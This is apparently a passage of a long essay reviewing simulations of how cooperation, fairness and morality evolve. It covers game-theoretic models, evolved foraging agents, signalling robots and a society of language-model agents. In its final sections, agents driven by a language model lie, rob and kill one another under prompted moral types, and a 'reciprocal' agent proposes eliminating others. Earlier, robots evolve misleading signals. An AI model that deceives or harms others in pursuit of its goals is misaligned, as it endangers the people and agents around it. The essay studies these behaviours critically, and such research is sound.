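Selection can favour helping even when agents have no memory, if helpers are neighbours. In the network model, each agent interacts only with the *k* agents linked to it. A helper gives up *c* of its payoff for each neighbour, and that neighbour gains *b*, whatever it does in return. At each step, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to replace it. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed. Clusters of helpers can then grow, because agents inside them receive help from all their neighbours.

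The condition *b*/*c* > *k* means that selection favours helping more easily when agents have fewer neighbours. On a grid where each robot has four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times its cost, so selection would not favour top-ups with *b* = 3. Nowak's derivation assumes that selection is weak, the population is large, and agents compete for places with the same neighbours they help. The condition is not exact for any of the irregular networks found in real life, but simulations suggest that it is a very good approximation for many of them.

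Group selection works on two levels, between individuals and between groups. In the model Nowak uses, helpers benefit only members of their own group, and successors join their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size *n*, it may split in two, and another group dies out to make room. Free riders always do better than helpers inside a mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split more often than groups of free riders. This can outweigh the free riders' advantage within groups.

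Suppose there are 20 groups of up to 10 robots, and *b*/*c* = 3. The threshold, 1 + *n*/*m*, is then 1.5, so selection favours helping. With groups of up to 50, the threshold rises to 3.5 and selection no longer favours helping. The formula assumes weak selection, many groups, rare splitting and no movement of robots between groups. If a group takes in *μ* migrants on average over its lifetime, the threshold becomes 1 + *μ* + *n*/*m*. With groups of up to 10, an average of two migrants per group would raise the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5, and selection would no longer favour helping.

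Nowak's payoffs for group selection and kin selection have the same structure if relatedness, *r*, is set to *m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the number of groups and *n* is the maximum group size. With 20 groups of up to 10, *r* is 2/3, so Hamilton's rule requires a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.5, the same threshold as for group selection. The same reasoning explains why generous reward networks succeeded under assortative matching in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, since generous agents mostly helped other generous agents.

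Nowak leaves punishment off the list. Punishing a free rider leaves the punisher worse off and benefits everyone the free rider would have exploited, so it is itself a kind of help that needs explaining. Punishment can increase cooperation, but all the evolutionary models of it that he knew also relied on reputations, groups or networks.

### Dividing a cake

In the donation game, more help is always better for the population, so the only obstacle to selection for helping is free riding. Fairness is different because several ways of sharing may work, and some of them favour one side. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a case in which two agents must divide a cake to which neither has any special claim. Each demands a share without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both agents get what they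 asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Most people demand half, but rationality alone doesn't explain why. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), the philosophers Jason Alexander and Brian Skyrms point out that a perfectly rational Jack may demand 90 per cent because he expects Jill to demand 10. He may expect this because he thinks she expects him to demand 90. Even if each knows that the other is rational, any pair of demands remains possible.

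Skyrms therefore asked which demands evolution would favour. In the simplest version of his model, each agent inherits one of three demands, meets others at random, and leaves successors in proportion to the cake it gets. The table shows the share that an agent making the demand on the left receives when paired with each kind of partner.

| Own demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
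|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (equal) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A modest newcomer gets only a third and a greedy one gets nothing, so the equal split is evolutionarily stable. Neither of the other demands is stable by itself. Greedy agents would exploit a modest population, and modest agents would invade a greedy population because greedy agents get nothing when they meet each other.

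Yet a mixture of the two can last. Suppose half the population is modest and half is greedy. A modest agent always gets 1/3. A greedy agent gets 2/3 from half of its meetings and nothing from the rest, which also averages 1/3. An agent that demanded half would succeed only against modest agents, so it would average 1/4 and leave fewer successors than either type. If greedy agents become slightly more common, they meet each other more often and their numbers fall back. The mixture wastes a third of the cake on average, but a small group of equal splitters cannot spread through it.

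Under the same rules, the outcome depends on where a population starts. A population with equal numbers of all three types moves to the equal split, while one that is 50 per cent modest, 10 per cent equal and 40 per cent greedy moves to the mixture. If every starting point is equally likely, a little over 70 per cent of populations reach the equal split, according to numerical solutions of the equations. The rest settle into the mixture, where inequality is permanent.

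### Does meeting one's own kind rescue fairness?

Skyrms's remedy was correlation, a tendency for agents to meet others of the same type. If a type makes up a fraction *p* of the population, its members meet one another with probability *p* + *e*(1 − *p*), where *e* is the degree of correlation. Correlation favours the equal split because agents that demand half do well when they meet each other, while greedy agents do badly.

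A small correlation is enough to let equal splitters invade. At *e* = 0.2, greedy agents meet each other more often, so the mixture shifts to 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy, where both types still average 1/3. The first few equal splitters have 20 per cent of their meetings with each other and 50 per cent with modest agents. They get half the cake in those 70 per cent of meetings, for an average of 0.35. This beats 1/3, so they spread and the mixture collapses. By the same calculation, they can invade whenever *e* is above 1/6. Skyrms found that from a correlation of 0.2 upwards, practically every population containing all three types ended with the equal split.

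D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced these results with a finite simulated population but questioned the assumption that individuals tend to meet others with the same strategy. Relatives who stay close together, or children taught by the same parents, might well share a strategy. But Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover people who choose their strategies by looking at which ones do well. Among such people, the greedy have reason to avoid one another, and the modest have no reason to care whom they meet because they always get their third.

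D'Arms and colleagues therefore let only the equal splitters seek out each other, again with a correlation of 0.2, and the mixture of modest and greedy agents became stable once more. When greedy agents meet each other no more often than chance, the population stays half modest and half greedy, and a rare equal splitter succeeds in only 60 per cent of its meetings. It averages 0.30, just below the 1/3 that the others average. When the researchers also let greedy agents avoid each other, the range of starting points leading to the mixture grew by about 67 per cent. Reducing agents' payoffs for the effort of finding suitable partners enlarged it by roughly another 13 per cent, since modest agents kept their full payoffs.

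They also asked how often life resembles the game. In ordinary bargaining, no referee takes the cake away, although food can spoil during an argument and a damaging fight can use up whatever the winner gains. People in such disputes usually know each other, so it is even harder to assume that they meet at random or only by type.

The most persuasive reply is based on agents' location. Alexander and Skyrms placed agents on a grid, where they bargained with their neighbours and imitated successful ones. The population almost always reached the equal split, and did so quickly. Agents did not have to search for suitable partners. Copying creates clusters of similar agents, and a greedy agent surrounded by other greedy agents can't leave. Alexander later used a similar spatial model to answer D'Arms and colleagues, arguing that it reached fairness more robustly.

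This answers the objection that correlation was an arbitrary addition, but only for populations that live and learn locally. Even in those populations, fairness isn't guaranteed. Weisbuch (2018), in *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, also put bargaining agents on a grid, but had them choose demands based on fading memories of past profits, with some randomness. Depending on the settings and starting conditions, the population could settle into fairness, lasting inequity or disorder. How agents learn can therefore affect the outcome as much as whom they meet.

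### Successful helping and ethical conduct

These conditions can favour help whether or not it is admirable. For example, twenty copies of one courier robot might top up each other's batteries and together keep every other robot away from the charger. Their relatedness is high and the benefits are large, so Hamilton's rule can predict that their habit will spread. The calculation leaves out the patients whose samples are stuck in the corridor, because *b* and *c* count only successors, but an ethics would have to account for those patients.

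The cake model has a similar gap. An agent that demands half doesn't object when two others divide a cake unequally, and it would demand more if it had inherited a higher number. D'Arms and colleagues had substantial doubts that this tendency amounts to a concept of justice, but set those doubts aside to examine the model. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* gets somewhat closer to values by studying whether agents that dislike inequality can survive competition with selfish ones in a variant of the same game. In that variant, selection acts on agents' preferences, and their demands follow from those preferences.

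Reputation models also come closer to a norm than the other models, because their agents judge how third parties treat one another and withhold help from those who behave badly. In these models, "good" is a label that determines who gets help next. If *b*/*c* and *q* are high enough, agents that follow the label provably outlast those that ignore it, but that is no reason to think the agents labelled good are morally good.

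## Experiments with simple agents and robots

In the donation game, an agent decides only whether to help. Some researchers have tried to evolve something closer to a moral code by placing agents in a world where they can find food, rob neighbours and raise young. These agents had no language, so they couldn't have learned their behaviour from human writing.

### Foragers and thieves

Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, put 200 agents on a grid of 900 cells. Each round, new food appeared in about 6 per cent of the cells, and an agent that reached some could gain up to 20 points of health. Every agent lost 10 points a round and died when its health ran out or when it reached the age of 100 rounds.

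Each agent inherited between five and seven if-then rules. The conditions could refer to nearby food, and to the age or health of the agent itself or of certain neighbours, such as the closest or the weakest. The four possible actions were wandering, foraging, stealing 25 points of health from another agent, and giving another agent a quarter of one's own health. For example, a rule might make an agent rob its weakest neighbour whenever its own health fell below 20. If no rule applied, the agent foraged.

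Two agents within sight of each other could have a child if both were at least 18 rounds old and had at least 50 points of health. The child took a quarter of each parent's health and a random mixture of their rules, with a 2 per cent chance of mutation. There was no separate score for selecting parents, so rules spread if they kept their carriers alive and well fed. Each run lasted 20,000 rounds.

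Spronck and Berendsen measured ethics with a classification borrowed from Jaffe, an earlier writer on altruism. They classed foraging and wandering as "social investment", which harms neither the agent nor its society. Stealing was "destructive egoism", which benefits the agent and harms society, and sharing was "true altruism", which leaves the agent worse off without harming society. The researchers then counted what adult agents did in the last 5,000 rounds. They considered a society ethical if it avoided destructive egoism, and they looked especially for some true altruism. This measure does not penalise an agent for foraging while a neighbour starves.

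They compared four designs, two of them in several versions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of action, averaged over 20 runs. The remaining actions were wandering.

| Design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family, with a parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Family, no instinct, stealing removed | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |
| Memory | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
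| Reputation as a running balance | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation, friendly forever | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, hostile forever | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

In the minimal design, agents stole almost as often as they foraged. A theft could give an agent more health than a cell of food, stealing went unpunished, and agents got nothing in return for giving. When Spronck and Berendsen made food more plentiful, the agents stole more, and they did not share at any level of food.

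The family design made children helpless. A child started with 40 points of health, lost 10 a round like everyone else, and could eat only 3 points at a time for its first five rounds. Parents could recognise their own children, so they could in principle have rules for sharing with them. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Few agents in the random first generation had a rule for feeding children, and thieves easily killed the children who were fed.

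Spronck and Berendsen next added an instinct that made an agent share with its child when none of its rules applied. The societies survived, but their rules contained almost no sharing, because the instinct already made parents share. Finally, the researchers removed the instinct, filled all 900 cells with agents and took stealing off the list of actions. They ran this version 2,000 times, and 20 societies survived. In these societies, parents had evolved to feed their children, and sharing made up about 15 per cent of actions.

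This is one of the two settings behind the paper's claim that ethical behaviour can evolve, but it supports the claim only weakly. Any society whose parents didn't share died out, so the surviving societies were bound to have parents who shared. The experimenters had also removed theft, and Hamilton's rule already predicts that parents will feed their own young.

Memory had less effect than Spronck and Berendsen had hoped. Each agent recorded what every other agent had given it or stolen from it, and its rules could treat friendly, hostile and neutral neighbours differently. Theft fell by about nine percentage points, but sharing hardly changed. The researchers suggest that agents lived too briefly and moved too much to meet the same neighbours often. If so, the chance of another encounter was too low to satisfy Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity.

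Reputation made these accounts public. When it depended on the balance of an agent's gifts and thefts, the results were similar to those for memory. Under the "friendly forever" setting, one gift gave an agent a good reputation for life, even if it later stole. This was the other setting that produced altruism, and agents evolved rules for sharing with friendly or neutral neighbours. But sharing made up only 3.7 per cent of actions, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points between runs, and more than a third of actions were still thefts.

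Under "hostile forever", a single theft marked an agent as hostile for life. Sharing didn't evolve, but theft fell to 20 per cent, the lowest level in any design that allowed it. The agents evolved rules for robbing hostile neighbours, so thieves robbed other thieves, and many died before they were old enough to mate. This comes closer to a norm than anything else in the study, because other agents now punished theft. The classification nevertheless counts robbing a thief as destructive egoism. The reputation system had the same flaw, since an honest agent that robbed a thief would itself become hostile for life, which left punishment to agents already marked as hostile. The true level of theft was probably higher than 20 per cent, because the count left out everything done by agents that died young.

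Spronck and Berendsen thought that their results lent credibility to an evolutionary origin for human morality, but also that ethical behaviour is harder to evolve than it seems.

### Adding a way to cooperate

The agents in that world could give, but they couldn't act together. *Evolutionary Cooperation in a Multi-Agent Society* (De Vries and Spronck, 2017) added a joint action and divided nutrition into food and water, which agents could digest only in equal amounts. An agent foraging alone could collect only one of the two in a round. An agent that chose to cooperate gave up part of its stores, gathered either food or water, and put what it found into a pool. The agents that cooperated in that round then divided the pool equally.

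The researchers varied the fee from 0 to 4 units, with 20 runs at each level. They then repeated the experiment with agents that inherited a talent for one kind of nutrition. These agents collected one and a half times the normal amount of that kind and half the normal amount of the other. When they cooperated, they always gathered the kind they were good at. The table shows the percentage of actions that were cooperation or theft.

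| Fee | Cooperate, no talents | Steal, no talents | Cooperate, with talents | Steal, with talents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 58.0 | 36.4 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 47.2 | 58.0 | 38.6 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 55.7 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 44.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 41.5 | 38.2 | 49.0 |

As the fee rose, cooperation almost disappeared without talents but remained common with them, even at the highest fee. De Vries and Spronck conclude that individual differences make cooperation more worthwhile. They describe the society with talents and a fee of 1 as morally superior to their baseline, which had no cooperative action.

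That judgment rests on a small change. Social investment rose from about 54 to 61 per cent of actions, and theft fell from 46 to 39 per cent, while the standard deviation of theft between runs was about 12 percentage points. Cooperation mostly replaced solitary foraging, which the classification already counted as good. The baseline also had no talents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of working together from the effect of collecting 50 per cent more.

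The cooperative action isn't much of a moral test either. Only agents that paid the fee shared the pool, and none could hold back what it had gathered. Agents therefore couldn't free-ride as they could in the donation game, and had to evolve only a sense of when joining was worth the fee. De Vries and Spronck warn that experimenters must not build in the conclusions they seek, and say they gave no act a direct advantage in selection. But the talents gave cooperation an indirect advantage, since every cooperating agent received the foraging bonus and a solitary one often didn't.

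In the new baseline, a theft brought at most 15 units and a cell of food up to 30, yet agents still stole 46 per cent of the time. So the high reward for theft can't have been the whole reason that stealing was so common in the earlier experiment.

### Judging suicide, coercion and abortion by their utility

Both of those studies drew on earlier work by Steven Mascaro. In *Evolving Ethics* (2010), he, Korb, Nicholson and Woodberry simulated some of the most disputed subjects in human ethics, including altruism, sexual coercion and abortion. Each agent had a life span, a level of health and a level of utility (a number for how well things were going). Agents inherited the rules or decision trees that chose their actions, and the mutation rate could itself mutate.

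In *Suicide as an evolutionary stable strategy* (2001), Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson studied agents that could kill themselves and found that suicide could be evolutionarily stable when it helped others survive. According to Spronck and Berendsen, suicide can keep the number of agents in line with a varying food supply. Some *E. coli* bacteria also die in a way that helps others, bursting to release a toxin that kills unrelated competitors and leaves more room for their kin.

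The experiments on sexual coercion depended on parental investment, which is what each parent gives up for its offspring. In *Parental Investment and Reproductive Strategies* (2002), Mascaro, Korb and Nicholson reported that because females invested more in each child, they were less healthy and less willing to mate by consent, and males became more likely than females to force a mating. The researchers considered this clear support for a view that some evolutionary psychologists hold about humans.

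This support depends on an assumption, however. Stocker explains in a review of *Evolving Ethics* that the simulations assumed coercion is a heritable adaptation, while a rival hypothesis treats it as a side effect of other traits. The experiments can show what would follow if coercion were a heritable adaptation, but not that it is one in people. Sterner (2012), in *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, also criticised the book for not analysing the extensive real-world evidence on ageing, rape, suicide and abortion.

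The effect of abortion depended on the environment. Stocker reports that it increased the population's fitness when the food supply fell unexpectedly, particularly if children needed a lot of care after birth. An agent that ended a pregnancy during a famine could save resources for a child with a better chance of survival.

Mascaro and colleagues judged all this conduct by act utilitarianism, which applies the utilitarian standard to each action separately, because a computer can easily add up utilities. This standard also let them ask separately whether a behaviour could evolve and whether it made the population better off, which is an advantage over treating whatever evolves as good. For example, a male that forces matings might leave more offspring while making the population worse off, and the simulation could measure both effects.

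But a fixed score limits what experimenters can discover. Suppose ten agents can either share some food equally, which gives each a utility of 9, or let one agent take it all, which gives that agent 100 and the others nothing. The totals are 90 and 100. If a population evolved the equal division, its utilitarian score would be 10 lower than if one agent took everything. Experimenters who relied on the score would count fairness as a mistake, although it would be acceptable under many human ethical theories. They would also miss a value that no human theory contains, because the score would have no term for it.

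The limit would be even tighter if the score also determined which agents reproduced, as agreement with human judgments does in Howard and Muntean's proposal. If the score is used only after a run, the unfamiliar conduct stays in the records, where someone with another standard could find it. The score also depends on someone's decision about how much a meal or an injury contributes to an agent's utility, and Stocker notes that the book left the evolution of utility itself mostly to future work.

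### The robots that stopped giving away the food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) in Lausanne gave robots a blue light that initially had no meaning, unlike the grid foragers' actions, whose meanings were fixed. They placed ten robots at a time in a simulated arena three metres square, with food in one part and poison in another. The food and poison gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. For every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained one point at the food or lost one at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might lose its own place.

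The robots inherited the 30 connection weights of a small neural network, which controlled their wheels and their light. Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of ten copies of one robot and colonies of ten unrelated robots. They bred each kind in two ways, either from the best fifth of all robots or from the members of the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies evolving for 500 generations in each run. In a matching set of control runs, the robots' lights didn't work.

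When each colony consisted of identical robots and colonies competed with one another, two signalling codes evolved. In 12 runs, the robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260, compared with 197 for signalling poison. Yet no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would mislead its companions, and one that changed its response would misread their signals, so a worse code could persist because the whole colony already used it.

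Unrelated robots that competed as individuals, by contrast, tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than control colonies that couldn't signal. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction began by accident. Early robots flashed at random, and since they crowded around the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached the light found food sooner, and once this attraction had evolved, robots gained an advantage by lighting up away from the food.

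Mitri, Floreano and Keller examined this conflict more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009). The robots again began by flashing at random and gave away the food by crowding around it. By the 50th generation, they had become much less likely to light up near food than elsewhere, but lighting up near food never disappeared completely. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food lost less by doing so, and selection against the behaviour weakened. After about 500 generations, roughly 60 per cent of robots never lit up near food, while about 10 per cent did so most of the time.

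These figures come from a popular article, *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009), whose title reflects how the story spread. No robot's weights changed during its life, so retellings are wrong to say that the robots learned to lie. "Lie" is also inexact, because the main change in the 2009 experiment was that robots stopped shining their lights near the food, which is closer to keeping a secret.

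In the 2007 experiment, robots lit up in the wrong places and others followed the light, a strategy Floreano and colleagues call deceptive. In biology, the word can describe any signal that benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, whatever goes on inside either of them. Lying, in the ordinary sense, means trying to make someone believe something you think is false. But the robots' networks connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, and nothing in them represented what another robot believed. The robots also had no agreement to use the light honestly that they could then break.

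The experiment still shows that reliable signals can evolve when robots are related or their colonies compete, as the earlier test of Hamilton's rule would suggest. But these robots couldn't have developed a norm of honesty. Their cameras measured only how much red and blue light came from each direction, so a robot couldn't recognise another that had misled it, remember the offence or refuse to follow that robot again.

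### Promises and apologies

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and colleagues give agents one capacity that seems important to human morality, such as keeping an agreement, and calculate whether it would spread in a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Their models contain no food or arena. Pereira and Lopes presented this kind of research as machine ethics in a 2020 book. White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, thought the book might interest policy makers too.

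An agent in these models holds a fixed strategy and sometimes copies another agent's. If the other agent earns *d* more, the probability of copying it is typically 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *β* is the strength of selection. With *β* = 1, an agent copies an equally successful one half the time, and one that earns 2 more about 88 per cent of the time. Because there are few strategies, researchers can often calculate how much time a population will spend with each one in the long run, instead of counting the results of separate simulation runs.

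In *Intention recognition promotes the emergence of cooperation* (2011), Han, Pereira and Santos introduced agents that use a partner's past moves to estimate whether it will cooperate next. These agents prevailed over tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, even when players made mistakes. The paper uses "intention" in a narrow sense, since the agents predict a partner's next move but do not model the reasons for it.

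Agreements are useful when agents have no past interactions to judge each other by. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts let agents propose a deal before a single game. The proposer gives up some of its payoff to arrange the deal, and a partner that accepts and then cheats owes compensation. With the courier robots' numbers, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a partner earns 2 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so any compensation above 1 makes cheating the worse choice. When the proposer had to give up little enough, the population reached high levels of cooperation, higher than with punishment alone.

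The model also contained free riders, which accepted and honored deals that other agents proposed but never paid to arrange one themselves. Cooperation rose further when proposers insisted on sharing the cost of arranging deals.

In longer relationships, agents sometimes make mistakes, and an agreement that ends at the first one won't last. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), the same four researchers let an agent that had defected pay its partner as an apology. Apologies worked only if the payment was large enough. With the numbers above, an agent gains 1 by cheating a cooperative partner, so it would still come out ahead after paying half a point to apologise. Large payments were rare without prior agreements and more common with them. A later paper with Martinez-Vaquero, *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), found that without apologies,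 agents took revenge when an agreement failed. Large enough apology payments allowed agreements to survive even when mistakes were frequent.

These models explain why an apology that requires little sacrifice might deserve suspicion. They don't show how apology begins, because the researchers included it as a strategy, and they treat an apology as sincere only in the sense that it requires a large sacrifice. The researchers also assume that an agent that breaks an agreement will hand over the compensation it owes. In the simulated hospital, someone would have to take the battery charge from a robot that refused to give it up.

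### What recurred, and what surprised the researchers

The most consistent finding across the experiments is that cooperation between strangers usually required an immediate return or a penalty for cheating. Agents that gained nothing from restraint robbed their neighbours or kept the food to themselves, whether written rules or neural networks controlled them. When agents did help, they helped children, copies of themselves or agents with a good reputation. None of the evolved foraging societies gave up theft when it was possible, even those in which most actions were cooperative.

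The effect of reputation also depended on apparently minor choices by the designer. Sharing appeared when a good reputation was permanent but not when it depended on a running balance, and theft fell most when a bad reputation was permanent. Chance mattered too, since identical conditions in the Lausanne experiments led to two opposite codes.

Several results surprised the researchers. Spronck and Berendsen were dismayed when every society with helpless children died out, and they had expected altruism in places where it did not appear. Floreano and colleagues had not expected robots to remain attracted to a misleading light. Mitri and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the robots never completely suppressed their signals. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes cooperation and altruism as sometimes surprising outcomes when robots evolve.

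The surprising results all involved familiar kinds of conduct that appeared, failed to appear or lasted. Researchers reported no norm that people would find hard to recognise. Most of these agents could hardly have produced one, because the researchers had defined every social action in advance, from stealing to apologising. The robots with a blue light had more freedom because the light had no preset meaning. They used it to announce food, warn of poison or draw competitors away. These uses have many parallels among animals, and no robot enforced any of them.

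## Experiments with populations of language models

The foragers and robots in those experiments could steal, share or flash a light, but they couldn't propose a deal in words or explain why they had turned one down. Language-model agents can do both. A courier robot controlled by a language model could tell its neighbour that it needs the charger first because its blood samples will spoil within the hour. It could also record whether the neighbour let it go first, and mention this a week later.

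These abilities remove some obstacles to cooperation. Agents can agree on a plan before any of them takes a risk. They can judge a neighbour by how it treated other agents, whereas Spronck and Berendsen had to build a reputation system for their foragers. The experimenter can also read what an agent wrote before it acted. But because the model learned from human writing, it is harder to tell what evolution has added.

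### A hunter-gatherer society in text

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, made four kinds of morality compete in a simulated prehistoric society. The conference version, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026), contains the agents' prompts and several case histories.

The society exists only as text, with no map or distances. Each agent has up to 40 health points, which gradually run down, and it dies when they reach zero or when it passes the age of 20. An agent can safely gather up to three plants at a time, worth 3 points each. An animal is worth about 13 points, but a hunter who misses loses 4. It takes around four hunters to have a 90 per cent chance of killing the animal in one round. Whoever lands the last blow gets all the points and decides whether to share them.

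Agents can also send messages, give away health points, fight and rob. A successful fight takes twice as many points from the victim as a successful robbery, but only the robber gains anything. An agent older than 4 with at least 12 points can have a child on its own. The parent loses 10 points. The child starts with about 3, so it will probably die unless somebody feeds it.

GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, made the agents' decisions. At each step it received an agent's situation, the events of the last 15 steps and the agent's notes. It then wrote up to 500 words of reasoning, updated the notes, and chose a plan and an action. It then received a second request to check its answer, including whether the answer was faithful to the agent's moral type, and to revise it.

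The notes had a fixed form. For every hunt, an agent had to record who had struck the animal, whether the winner shared fairly, whether the winner was a free rider, and what retaliation the agent planned. Resentment of a hunter who kept all the meat therefore didn't have to evolve, because the form already included entries for free riding and retaliation.

### Four moralities, four settings

The moral types come from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which concern widens from oneself to one's family and then to society. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for each:

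- A selfish agent cares only about living long and having as many children as possible. It does nothing for the children, and will lie, steal or fight when that helps.
- A kin-focused agent cares for its relatives and may rob or kill anyone else for their benefit.
- A reciprocal agent helps those who treat others well in return, which in practice means reciprocal and universal agents.
- A universal agent cares about everyone, including those who have hurt it. It never robs or fights, though it may stop working with someone who exploits it.

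The selfish type was hard to define because an agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to reproduce, so its line would end. Zhou and colleagues therefore made selfish agents want children but not care about their welfare, and compared them to fish that lay many eggs and abandon them.

Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted 80 steps. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's moral types, and they had two rounds to talk and share before each round of hunting or gathering. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions, by making food scarce, allowing only one round of talking and sharing, or hiding the types. The table shows, for each type, the number of runs in which at least one agent was alive at the end.

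| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | No survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One coordination round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation was the main driver of survival and that universal and reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes. The second conclusion is shaky because the table doesn't match their graphs of the individual runs, which are labeled with the types alive at the end. The table lists reciprocal agents as surviving in three of the runs with a single coordination round and two of the runs with hidden types, but the graph labels show one and none. It lists universal agents as surviving in four baseline runs, but the labels show three.

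According to the table, reciprocal agents survived in 10 of the 20 runs and kin-focused agents in 8. According to the labels, reciprocal agents survived in 6 and kin-focused agents in 8, so the two records disagree about which type survived more often. In both records, universal agents survived most often (12 or 11 runs, depending on the record) and selfish agents least often (4 runs).

With so few runs, luck could also explain some of the differences between settings. The failure of kin-focused agents in the two harshest settings is probably real. They survived in six of the 16 runs across the baseline and those two settings, and all six were baseline runs. If survivals were distributed at random, that would happen only once in 286 tries. The survival of universal agents in all four runs with hidden types could more easily be luck. The table lists eight survivals for them across the 12 runs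 of the baseline and hidden settings, and a random distribution would include all four hidden runs about one time in seven.

### Why family loyalty won and then failed

In the baseline, kin-focused agents benefited from the generosity of universal agents and joined some group hunts, but spent their surplus on their own families. Once a family was large enough, its members could hunt together without outsiders. Old parents also gave their remaining points to their children shortly before dying. Hamilton's rule predicts such gifts, since each went to an agent that was certain to carry the same type.

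The same habit could destroy a family that had no outside help. In one run with a single coordination round, a kin-focused agent with 15 points had a child, which left it with 5. It gave the child 2, kept 3, and starved when it could not find enough plants. The child died soon afterwards, though nobody had attacked either of them.

Having only one coordination round also made group hunts harder to arrange. In another episode, a universal agent proposed that four agents hunt together, but they had no second round to confirm who would do what. All four attacked the same animal without coordinating. One killed it, and the other three lost health and gained nothing. Kin-focused agents suffered most from the lack of time because they usually wanted a firm commitment before joining a hunt.

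These case histories help explain the counts, but they should be read with some caution. For example, the history of a successful kin-focused family continues to step 150, although the runs in the table ended at step 80.

### The cost of moral judgment

An agent that cooperates only with the right partners must first find out who they are. This takes time, and agents have short lives. The agent may also mistakenly exclude an ally or be excluded itself. Zhou and colleagues call this the cost of moral judgment, and they think it decides which type wins. Universal agents avoid most of this cost because they help without checking. Their prompt also forbids violence, so they seldom do anything others could mistake for hostility.

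If this is right, reciprocal agents should do best when partners are easy to judge, and universal agents when partners are hard to judge. The runs with hidden types fit this, since universal agents survived in all four and reciprocal agents in at most two. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and lost a possible partner.

Zhou and colleagues also cite the runs with a single coordination round, but these are weaker evidence. In the table, reciprocal agents survived more of these runs than universal agents did, contrary to the prediction. Only the graph labels show universal agents ahead, by two runs to one. Agents in these runs could also still see everyone's type, so although they had too little time to coordinate a hunt, they didn't have to work out whom to trust.

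A more direct test would hide the agents' types and let each agent spend a set number of health points to learn a neighbour's type. If the resources used in judging others matter as much as Zhou and colleagues believe, universal agents should do better as that number rises.

Hiding the types protected selfish agents only for a while. In one run, two of them accepted invitations to group hunts, never shared, and sometimes robbed weak neighbours. Both lived out their lives and left children. Between steps 40 and 55, other agents' notes began to show that nobody had ever seen these families give anything away. The others stopped inviting them to hunt, and the families starved. This resembles Nowak's indirect reciprocity, except that the agents worked out the reputations from their own records and conversations. The researchers had supplied the form for those records, but not a formula for turning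 deeds into a score.

### Selfish agents against one another

On the second step of one run with scarce food, a selfish agent attacked the only other selfish agent. It reasoned that the other agent was a rival for reproduction and was more dangerous because it was of the same type. The attack reduced the victim from 20 points to 14, and more attacks followed. The victim didn't fight back but tried to arrange hunts with the cooperative agents, who ignored it.

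On the first step, a reciprocal agent had sent a message calling both selfish agents threats and proposing to eliminate them once the others were stronger. A kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim on step 10, and the group killed the other selfish agent on step 15, before either had reproduced.

Zhou and colleagues call killings among selfish agents "self-purging" and count them among their two central mechanisms. Their paper *Why Are We Moral?*, however, treats self-purging as an additional observation and describes such killings as rare. The prompt for selfish agents doesn't mention other selfish agents, so the hostility between them was the language model's own inference. This is unsurprising, since the model was trained on many stories in which thieves turn on each other.

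Selfish lines also had a simpler reason to fail. Selfish parents left their children with about 3 points and no help, and Spronck and Berendsen had already found that societies die out when helpless children go unfed. An experimenter could measure how much fighting contributed to the failure by running the same world without fighting or robbery and counting how often selfish agents still disappeared.

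The episode also makes it less clear what "moral" means here. The reciprocal agent, whose prompt described it as fair, respectful and just towards its allies, proposed two killings on the first step because of a visible label.

### Selection without new moralities

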